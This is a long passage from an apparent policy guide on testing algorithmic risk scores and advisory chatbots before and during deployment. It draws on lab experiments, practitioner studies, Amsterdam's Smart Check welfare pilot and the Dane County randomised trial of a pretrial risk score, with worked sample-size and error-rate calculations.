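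Dressel and Farid also told participants after each answer whether it was right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and varied this feedback. Participants did about as well as the algorithm under the original conditions, but much worse when they received no feedback and the outcome was rare, as violent reoffending is. The feedback had probably taught them how common reoffending was. Judges, by contrast, learn the outcome of a release weeks or months later, if at all.

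In Green and Chen's experiment, feedback made predictions worse. Each outcome was either yes or no, and after seeing the first one, many participants began to answer as if they could be certain. The share of 0 per cent answers nearly doubled for defendants and nearly tripled for borrowers. Rewards fell because the Brier formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. People who can answer only yes or no, as in Dressel and Farid's experiment, cannot exaggerate a percentage in this way.

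An agency's test should give participants the same feedback its officials get and ask for the same kind of answer. Otherwise, the test may measure how participants adapt to the experiment.

### Whether people can tell how good the tool is

After each of the 2019 experiments, Green and Chen asked participants how accurate the score was and compared their answers with its actual accuracy in the cases each person saw. They found no relationship in the first experiment. In the second, participants could not judge the score's accuracy however it was presented, and those who made their own prediction first tended to rate the score lower when it had been more accurate.

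Participants were no better at judging themselves. In the first experiment, the more confident they were, the worse they had done.

This test was hard to pass because everyone used the same tool in each setting, so its accuracy varied between participants only because they saw different cases. Most participants never learned the outcomes, so they couldn't check the scores. The rest saw 40 outcomes, which is little evidence for judging whether a percentage is accurate. The finding shows that people miss modest differences in a tool's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a very inaccurate tool. An agency could test this by inserting a few absurd scores, such as a very high risk for someone with no record, and counting how many participants reject them.

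### Unequal responses to the same score

*Disparate Interactions* takes its name from a difference in how participants responded to scores for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than the unaided group's average prediction, participants moved 68 per cent of the way towards the score for Black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants. When the score was lower, they moved about 60 per cent of the way for both.

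Green and Chen describe the first difference as a 25.9 per cent stronger influence, which is a relative figure. In absolute terms, a higher score raised predicted risk by 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants. This 1.3-point gap is small for one person but could matter in a court that handles thousands of cases.

Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score more often for Black defendants (30 per cent of answers) than for white defendants (22 per cent). Race had no significant effect on departures from the score once Green and Chen accounted for the defendant's record. Participants went above the score for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and Black defendants had more of these on average. The score had already counted this record, so participants were counting it twice. Judges could make the same mistake without paying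 any attention to race. A validation study would not detect it, because it arises only when someone adjusts the score.

*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts Green and Chen's result on race with that of Dressel and Farid, who did not find that race influenced people's predictions. The two findings are compatible, because Dressel and Farid's participants worked without a score, while Green and Chen measured how people responded to one.

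### Deciding before seeing the score

Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting an algorithm's predictions. Asking participants for their own prediction first produced the most accurate predictions for both defendants and borrowers, and the smallest racial differences.

The gain in accuracy over simply showing the score was small, at 0.008 for bail and 0.011 for loans. Each difference was statistically significant on its own, but Green and Chen compared several presentations, which makes a chance finding more likely. The result was the same in both settings, which reduces that risk.

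Much of the benefit appeared before participants saw the score for each case. Their first predictions about defendants averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score, and the average rose to 0.782 after they saw the score. Green and Chen suggest that participants had learned to predict better from the scores on earlier cases. If so, a court might get part of the benefit by using scores to train judges on past cases.

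Asking people for their own prediction before showing them the score seems to have a larger effect on racial differences, but one of the two measures exaggerates it. Green and Chen report that it cut the racial gap in the score's influence by 81.5 per cent. For these participants, they measured influence against each person's own first prediction, but for the others they used the average prediction of people who saw no score. Any racial difference already present in the first prediction would therefore not count. The other measure, how far final answers departed from the score, was calculated the same way for all participants. On that measure, the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

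A court could try this easily. In Dane County, staff printed the PSA scores before hearings began. They could hand each printout to the commissioner only after the commissioner had noted a provisional decision. The extra step would take time in hearings that last only a few minutes, and a commissioner who has written down a decision may be reluctant to change it.

### When a better prediction leads to a different policy

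Participants in the 2019 experiments only made predictions, but officials also have to decide how much risk to accept. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), 2,140 people considered either bail cases or applications for government home improvement loans, which were meant to help people on low incomes who could not get affordable credit from a bank.

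About a quarter of the participants predicted risk and the rest made decisions. Half of each group saw a score. Green and Chen did not ask anyone to do both, because asking for a risk estimate would make people think more about risk. They used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant as an estimate of the risk the decision-makers perceived. This let them compare decisions made with and without the score at the same level of perceived risk.

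| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

When given a score, participants detained fewer of the people they considered low risk and more of those they considered high risk. When deciding on loans, they became more cautious at every level of risk.

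Green and Chen then simulated decisions about more than 4,000 defendants and 4,000 borrowers. They compared the observed behaviour with a hypothetical in which the score changed people's predictions but not how they weighed risk. The change in how people weighed risk widened the gap between Black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points and raised the loan rejection rate from 14.9 to 23.2 per cent. The paper's abstract gives these increases as 1.9% and 8.3%, but both are percentage points. In relative terms, the racial gap grew by about a third and rejections by more than half.

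Both comparisons are with the hypothetical. Without a score, the simulated rejection rate was 22.2 per cent, so introducing the score raised it by only one point. The main loss was the extra lending that better predictions could have allowed. In the bail simulation, the change in weighing reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. People would disagree about whether fewer detentions justify a wider gap between the two groups.

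Both tools would have passed a test of predictive accuracy, because showing the score raised the average reward from 0.72 to 0.75 for bail and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans. Two people can make identical predictions and still tolerate different amounts of risk, so measuring predictions alone could not reveal the shift in risk tolerance. Grading the decisions as if they were predictions would have made the shift look like an improvement in the bail simulation, where it raised the share of decisions that matched the outcome from 57.7 to 60.4 per cent.

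Participants who saw a score gave more weight to risk in their decisions but expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, so asking them would not have revealed this shift.

The evidence that people weighed risk differently is indirect, because nobody measured what each decision-maker believed. Showing everyone the same score makes their views of a defendant more alike, and this alone could strengthen the measured link between average perceived risk and detention. For loans, showing the score lowered the average risk people predicted from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, while rejections hardly changed. People may have become more cautious, as Green and Chen conclude, or they may have used the score to decide which number to write down while applicants seemed just as risky to them as before.

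Green and Chen reject the explanation that the score simply influenced participants who made decisions less than those who made predictions. They point out that almost half of the applicants whose predicted risk fell became more likely to be rejected. But if the score had little effect on rejections, chance would move many applicants in each direction. Whichever explanation is right, the score made people much better at predicting loan defaults but did not improve their lending decisions, so an agency's test should ask participants to decide as well as predict.

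The method gives repeatable results, although repeatable results from lay people can still be a poor guide to how judges will behave. Before the main experiment, Green and Chen reran an earlier trial with about 250 people to check whether the pandemic had changed behaviour. Average predictions about the same 100 defendants were very similar in both trials (correlation 0.94), as were detention rates (0.97).

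### What carries over to officials

Judges have experience that online workers lack, and they often trust algorithms less. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. They also cite research in which people with more expertise were less willing to take advice. An experiment with lay participants may therefore overstate how much a risk score will change judges' decisions.

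Laboratory experiments may understate racial differences because participants read the word "Black" or "white" in a profile, while a judge sees a face and hears a name. The experiments also last about 20 minutes, which is too short to show how people's use of a score changes over months.

Officials work under pressures that an online task leaves out. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges coping with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny selectively cited scores to justify punitive decisions. Lay participants who earn a few dollars and aren't accountable to anyone have no reason to do this, so an experiment could miss the behaviour completely, however many people took part.

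Other behaviour is easier to reproduce. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. Researchers could check whether lay people do the same, then test whether different displays make them pay more attention to middling scores.

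Green and Chen accept that results from laypeople do not directly describe experts, but they give reasons to expect some overlap. Judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as other people, and some field studies have found racial differences like those in the experiments. These similarities make it plausible that a problem found in the experiments will also occur in practice, but they do not show how large it will be. An agency should therefore not use a figure such as 1.9 percentage points in a forecast for its own courts.

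Green and Chen defend experiments with lay participants as a way to find problems early. For that purpose, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If lay people count prior convictions twice, an agency knows to check whether its judges do too. But lay people face none of the pressures of a courtroom, so even if they use the score well, the agency still has to find out whether judges will.

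One possible remedy is to ask people for their own prediction before showing them the score. This improved lay people's predictions, but the 2021 experiment did not test whether it would also stop the score from changing how much risk they accept. An agency could add that test to its own experiment for a few thousand dollars.

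## Tests with judges, officers and caseworkers before launch

An agency that has tested a risk score on lay people can run a similar experiment with the officials who would use it. This is harder to arrange, because officials are few and busy, but it shows whether they respond to the score as lay people do. The agency can then move closer to real work in steps, from hypothetical cases to interviews and observation, then to a silent run, in which officials don't see the scores, and finally to a limited pilot.

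### Judges sentencing an invented defendant

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave 340 judges a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions, chosen at random, and sentenced him to probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the man was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information. The table gives the chance that a judge chose jail or prison. The figures come from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which summarises the study and quotes it at length.

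| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk information included | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Without the risk information, judges were 13.7 percentage points less likely to incarcerate the poorer man than the richer one, and with it they were 16.8 points more likely to. If equal numbers of judges read each version, the overall incarceration rate was about 53 per cent either way, so a court that tracked only that rate would have concluded that the information made no difference.

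Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty can make someone seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another, and that risk information may lead judges to focus on the likelihood of another crime. Green and Chen's lay participants also weighed risk differently once they saw a score.

The estimated effect is large but imprecise: with about 85 judges per version, the total swing of 30.5 points has a margin of error of about 21 points in each direction. Skeem and colleagues also warn that they may have overestimated it, because they chose a borderline case, where a defendant's wealth is most likely to matter, and because judges in court see fuller files and meet the people involved. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reviews earlier field studies, notes that effects in real institutions are often smaller than studies of a model in isolation would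 predict. The experiment shows a new disparity but not which judges made mistakes, because there is no way to look up the correct sentence for an invented defendant.

### Professionals overseeing a recommender that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a tool that they know may discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained recommenders to predict the results, some using gender and nationality ("generic") and others using neither ("fair"). The generic recommenders strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured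 Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had a fair recommender and 477 had a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic recommender that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

The professionals followed the fair and generic recommenders equally, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice.

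Despite this reluctance, the bias still affected their decisions. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. Those with a fair recommender did not favour women but still favoured Germans. Those with a generic recommender discriminated against women and Italians. In its own summary, the Commission concludes from these results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

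The payment scheme makes the result harder to apply to a public agency. Most participants would have earned more by following either recommender than they did by making their own choices, so someone who corrected the generic recommender's bias could expect to lose money. A loan officer may face the same conflict between earning more and correcting bias, but a caseworker has a legal duty to treat applicants equally and usually earns nothing from the outcome. An agency running such a test should tell officials what counts as a good decision in their job and score them on that.

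### When officials take advice

Dutch police officers trusted and followed an algorithm's recommendations more when these matched their professional intuition. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 officers up to three written scenarios, a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officers chose which of two places to go to to close off the area, after a mock system that predicted escape routes had recommended one. Explaining the recommendation made no difference.

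Officials who follow a tool only when they already agree with it decide no better than they would without it. Selten and colleagues think that the officers' behaviour may protect against faulty recommendations, but that it also limits how far a fair system can correct human bias.

Caseworkers who help people apply for US food benefits were more willing to change their answers. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 of them 45 multiple-choice questions about eligibility rules. A control group answered alone. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers planted wrong suggestions so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 per cent. As with a risk score, the chatbot advised and a person decided. The study also has the advantage that experts had verified the correct answers.

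| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average caseworker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Caseworkers trusted the chatbot too much on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. They trusted it too little on hard questions, where those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 per cent correctly, compared with 22 per cent in the control group. Improving the chatbot from good to nearly perfect therefore did little to improve their accuracy.

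Deliberately varying the accuracy shows an agency how good a tool must be before it is worth buying. But it also meant that the suggestions came from the researchers and not from a working chatbot, whose mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that about a third of the studies it examined simulated the AI, and cautions that such set-ups may not represent real situations.

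The control group in the caseworker experiment also had less help than caseworkers normally do, because Gosciak and colleagues asked all participants not to use Google, other chatbots or similar aids. Caseworkers can look up rules at work, so the chatbot would probably improve on current practice by less than the average gain of 21 points in the experiment. Participants also thought only about half of the questions reflected everyday situations with clients.

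### What interviews and observation add

An experiment can measure only the behaviour its designers thought to include. Interviews and observation help an agency decide what to include, and can reveal reasons for a tool's failure that accuracy figures would not show.

After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals took part in interviews and workshops. They doubted that an AI could rate a job interview, which was one of the recommender's inputs, and thought they were better judges of an applicant's particular circumstances. They complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well, and they wanted guidance on when to override the recommender. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. If an agency's staff would do the same, its written instructions on fairness matter as much as the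 screen design.

Watching people work shows details they may not think to mention, such as how short the hearings were that Greiner and colleagues observed in Dane County. Staff can also help design the tool. Nava, which built the chatbot used in the food benefits experiment, set up an advisory council of 12 caseworkers.

People's accounts of how they use a tool are weaker evidence of how they will decide with it than tests are. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* uses in-depth interviews to explore whether front-line staff ignore algorithmic tools, defer to them or combine them with their own judgment. Selten and colleagues read Snow's findings as showing that staff trust their intuitions. Interviews can reveal that trust, but not whether the intuitions are right. They also would not have revealed the change in how Green and Chen's participants weighed risk.

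### Silent runs and limited pilots

In a silent run, the algorithm scores real cases, but the people deciding them don't see the scores, so the scores don't affect the decisions. The agency can check whether its data reach the algorithm complete and on time. It can also see how many people the algorithm would flag, how often its scores conflict with staff decisions, and which groups those conflicts affect.

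A silent run on the invented judge's 1,000 cases would show the agency the 250 disagreements. If the agency could establish the right answers, it would also learn that the tool was right in 150 of them. It would not learn x and y, the numbers of right and wrong suggestions that would change the judge's decision, because the judge never sees the suggestions.

In pretrial release, an agency cannot determine even the split between 150 and 100, because it observes how defendants behave on release only for those who were released (the selective labels problem). This is easier for welfare agencies, because staff can recheck an application whether it was first approved or denied.

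In a limited pilot, some staff see the tool's output on real cases for a short time. This can show whether staff use the tool and who defers to it. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65 per cent of those with access used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time.

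In the experiment, by contrast, a suggestion appeared beside every question. If caseworkers consulted the chatbot on one question in ten and gained 21 points on those, their overall accuracy would rise by only about 2 points. Staff used the chatbot most where they took an active part in training and their organisation kept encouraging them, so an agency might be able to increase use.

A pilot affects real people, and it needs a comparison group to show whether decisions improved. Randomly assigning the cases would create that group and make the pilot a field trial.

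### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took Smart Check, a welfare algorithm, through most of these steps between 2019 and 2023. A caseworker there checks each welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. Officials were mindful of a national scandal in which the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud.

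The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. Amsterdam trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that this training data misrepresented applicants. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

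Before the pilot, the city completed data protection and human rights assessments. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

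The city then tested the model, in much the same way as a silent run, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, with no effect on the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

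Developers tried to remove the model's bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had merited investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the reverse for the rest. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group, and in internal tests it appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

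During the pilot, staff saw whether each application had been labelled "worthy of investigation" and the data that had led to the label. *Algorithm Register's Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool, describes three human steps after a positive label. One enforcement employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city planned work instructions and training to prevent automation bias, but the entry mentions no test of whether they worked.

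In the live pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the register gives April to July.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

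The accounts disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. According to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register's description fits Lighthouse's account better, because an employee who checks a case after seeing the label does not give an independent opinion. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results.

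Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If equal numbers of men and women applied, and the pilot wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men, a fair model would produce a gap at least that large about 16 per cent of the time. The pilot was too small to settle whether the model was biased against women.

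The city put the reweighted model straight into a live pilot. A second silent run on new applications could have tested the correction first and might have exposed the reversal without sending anyone to an investigator.

The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The team wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

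The testing kept a poor tool out of permanent use. However, Amsterdam returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. The Participation Council objected that such scoring violates applicants' rights regardless of the test results. The city council never voted on the question, and its members learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work.

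### A specification for a practitioner test

The test below would come after interviews and before a silent run. It suits decisions that experts can recheck, such as those on benefit applications. A court could use it only for past cases that ended in release, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

| Element | Specification |
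|---|---|
| Participants | Officials who would use the tool, picked at random from the staff list and given paid time, so that enthusiasts do not dominate |
| Cases | Several hundred recent local cases, each with an answer that two experts have confirmed independently; every official gets a random 30, under normal time limits |
| Arm 1 | Current practice, including the manuals and databases that staff normally use |
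| Arm 2 | The tool exactly as the agency would install it, with the planned training |
| Arm 3 (optional) | The same tool, but officials record a provisional decision before seeing its output |
| Measures | Decisions, each type of error by group, time per case, and overrides that corrected the tool or introduced a mistake |
| Stopping rule | Written limits, published before the first session |

Comparing the first two arms shows whether the tool improves decisions. The third arm shows why, because officials write down a provisional decision first, so the agency can count how often they switched from a wrong answer to a right one (x) and from a right answer to a wrong one (y). The third arm cannot replace the second, since writing down a provisional decision may change how people respond.

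The number of officials depends mainly on how small an improvement the agency wants to detect. Suppose that officials now get 30 per cent of cases wrong, and that the agency would adopt a tool that cut this to 25 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of decisions needed in each arm is

7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,247.

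This assumes that every decision is independent, but some officials are consistently better than others, so 30 decisions by one person provide less information than 30 decisions by 30 people. If the correlation between one official's decisions is 0.05, the agency must multiply the sample size by 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45. Each arm would then need about 3,055 decisions, which takes 102 officials, and the two main arms would need 204. At six minutes per case, each official would spend three hours, or 612 hours in total.

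Few counties have 204 judges, so courts would have to run the test together. An agency could run it with about 80 officials if each decided half of the cases without the tool and half with it. But Green and Chen's participants seemed to learn from earlier scores, so the cases without the tool would have to come first. The agency might then mistake the effects of practice or tiredness for an effect of the tool.

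Differences between groups are harder to detect. To find that the tool helps one group 5 points more than another, the agency would need about 320 officials, each reviewing 15 cases from each group. A smaller test could reveal a swing as large as the one among Skeem and colleagues' judges, but it could not show that the tool treats groups equally.

The stopping rule should state how the agency will weigh different errors, the smallest improvement that would justify continuing, and the largest increase in wrongful decisions it will accept for any group. Under Green's burden of proof, the agency does not adopt the tool if the result is inconclusive. For a live pilot, the rule should also set the number of cases and the dates for checking the results. An agency that checks every week and declares success at the first good result will often mistake chance for a real improvement. It can check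 for harm more often if it also sets in advance the level of harm at which it will halt the pilot.

Amsterdam had two criteria, fairness and better performance than caseworkers, but the published accounts give no numerical limit for either. When the results were disappointing, the project team and the responsible official could reasonably disagree about whether to continue. An agency that may want to extend a pilot should decide beforehand how long the extension may last and what result would justify it.

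## Randomised trials in courts and child protection

A field trial randomly assigns an algorithm's output to some real cases, or to some of the officials who decide them. Unlike laboratory tests, it includes factors such as lawyers' arguments, heavy caseloads and consequences for real people. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first such trial of a pretrial risk score and found no improvement in outcomes. Two trials in US child protection agencies had better results.

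### How Dane County assigned the printouts

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not influence which group a case joined, because only the clerk knew which number came next. Greiner and colleagues add that the software blocked staff from producing a printout in odd-numbered cases. The court clerk usually read out the number at the start of the hearing, so anyone present could notice a mistake.

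Random assignment mattered because the county was making many other changes at the time. It had cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, and it introduced text message reminders and ended routine drug testing. These reforms applied to both groups in the trial, but a before-and-after comparison, which non-randomised evaluations often have to rely on, would have mixed up their effects with that of the PSA.

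The county randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed the first 12 months and kept only each person's first hearing, which left 948 hearings with the printout and 943 without.

Accounts differ on how many judges took part. In *Better Together?*, a study of a child protection tool, Grimon and Mills (2025) write that the Dane County research evaluated only one judge, while Danser and colleagues refer to "Commissioners" in the plural. Greiner and colleagues report that Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted "the overwhelming majority" of the hearings, which reconciles the two accounts. Others must have handled the rest, but the trial essentially measured how one person used the PSA. More hearings before the same commissioner would make that measurement more precise without showing how another judge would respond.

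Hanson told the researchers in December 2019 that the PSA was the best tool he had and that it improved his decisions. He replied "I'd be astonished" when they asked what he would say if the PSA turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail.

### What the printout changed

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the commissioner's decisions with the PSA's recommendations in both groups. Cash bail, unlike a signature bond, requires a deposit before release.

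| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA chose cash bail, commissioner a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA chose a signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

The commissioner agreed with the PSA in most cases even without seeing it. Providing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The commissioner ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, so comparing those totals would not have revealed the change.

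When he had the printout, the commissioner overrode the PSA's recommendation in 232 cases, and in 162 of them he was more lenient than the PSA. Judges in Green's review, by contrast, often overrode a tool to detain someone. An agency therefore cannot assume that its own judges will override a tool in the same direction as judges elsewhere.

Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the printout affected men and women differently. It seemed to make decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk, and stricter for men whom the PSA rated as risky. In their counts, 79.1 per cent of women received a signature bond without the printout and 83.8 per cent with it, while the figure for men fell from 73.6 to 71.8 per cent. The gap between women and men grew by 6.6 points, but the margin of error is about 9 points either way. The printout had no substantial effect on racial differences.

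### Counting errors that nobody can see

More agreement with the PSA is an improvement only if the commissioner made fewer mistakes. Researchers can't count all of his mistakes directly because of selective labels, but random assignment lets them work around this.

Suppose that "release" means a signature bond and "fail" means that someone would miss court if given one. The commissioner can make two kinds of error: releasing someone who fails, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have failed. The total error rate is

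P(release, fail) + P(bail, no fail).

Court records show the first term but not the second. However, everyone who would not fail receives either release or bail, so

P(bail, no fail) = P(no fail) − P(release, no fail).

Putting this into the first formula gives an error rate of

P(release, fail) + P(no fail) − P(release, no fail).

The only term that nobody can observe is now P(no fail), the share of all defendants who would come to court if released. Whether a case number is odd or even has nothing to do with the defendant, so this share is the same in both groups, apart from chance. It cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. Writing 1 for the group with the printout and 0 for the group without it, the change in the error rate is

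[P₁(release, fail) − P₀(release, fail)] − [P₁(release, no fail) − P₀(release, no fail)].

Each extra person who goes free and returns to court means one fewer person faced bail needlessly. The trial can measure how much the printout changed the number of errors, but not how many errors the commissioner made in either group.

With the printout, 221 people received a signature bond and missed court, and 484 received one and did not. Without it, the figures were 218 and 487. The change is therefore

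(221/948 − 218/943) − (484/948 − 487/943) ≈ +0.008,

or 0.8 points more errors with the printout. The same calculation works for the other two outcomes that the PSA predicts. The margins in the table are simple 95 per cent margins worked out from the same counts.

| Outcome | Change in error rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.8 points | ±7.4 points |
| New crime | −1.7 points | ±7.3 points |
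| New violent crime | +2.0 points | ±5.0 points |

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method that accounts for defendants' characteristics and found no statistically significant change in errors on any of the three outcomes. They describe their estimates as relatively precise. Even so, the simple margin of error for missed court dates includes a fall of 6.6 points, more than the 5-point improvement that the practitioner test specified earlier was designed to detect. The interim results provide no evidence that the PSA helped, but they are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit.

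The figure of 0.8 also comes from the first version of the data, in which 29 per cent of people missed court. Ben-Michael and colleagues used an updated version, in which 18 per cent did.

For the invented judge, whose errors with the tool numbered 300 − x + y, a trial like this one would estimate y − x but not x and y separately, because no hearing is decided both with and without the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended bail and cases where it recommended release, and found no significant evidence in either group that the commissioner was overriding it correctly.

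### Where the calculation could go wrong

The unseen term cancels only if the printout affects defendants through the bail decision alone. Two practices in Dane County could have broken this condition. Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when announcing a decision, so defendants heard about it. Pretrial staff also normally used the PSA's recommended level of supervision when there was a printout and their own judgment when there was not. If one group was supervised more closely, that may have led some people in it to come to court. Among released people, 31.3 per cent missed court with the printout and 30.9 per cent without it, so there is no sign of a large effect. An agency planning a trial could avoid the second problem by setting supervision the same way in both groups.

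Hanson also said he became better at guessing what the PSA would have shown in cases without a printout. That would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the tool's effect. Experience with a tool can distort a trial in this and other ways, which is the concern behind a critique by the researchers Raji and Liu.

A more basic limitation is that the formula counts the commissioner's decision to require bail as correct whenever the person would have missed court if released without it, even if that person pays the bail and misses court anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on how someone would behave with bail as well as without it, but estimating both requires stronger assumptions.

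### What the PSA would have done alone

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, but the researchers knew what it recommended in every case. When it agreed with the commissioner, both were right or both were wrong. When it recommended bail and the commissioner released the person, the outcome showed which was right. The researchers could not tell which was right only when the commissioner required bail and the PSA recommended release, such as for 89 people in the group without the printout. Researchers can calculate the result once as if all of these people would have failed if released and once as if none would, and the true result must lie between the two. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed this range by combining information from both groups.

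They found the PSA harsher than the commissioner. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while he imposed it in 25 per cent, and it would have required bail unnecessarily more often than he did.

Whether the PSA was also less accurate overall than the commissioner depends on the outcome measured and on how people weigh the two errors. In the published version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy by new crimes. The data clearly favour the commissioner only if one needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. Below that the comparison is inconclusive, and the data don't favour the PSA at any weight they tested. For new violent crimes, the 2024 version put the threshold at 0.35, so the commissioner did better even if the two errors are equally bad. Violent crimes were rare, so nearly every extra bail order counts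 as needless on that measure.

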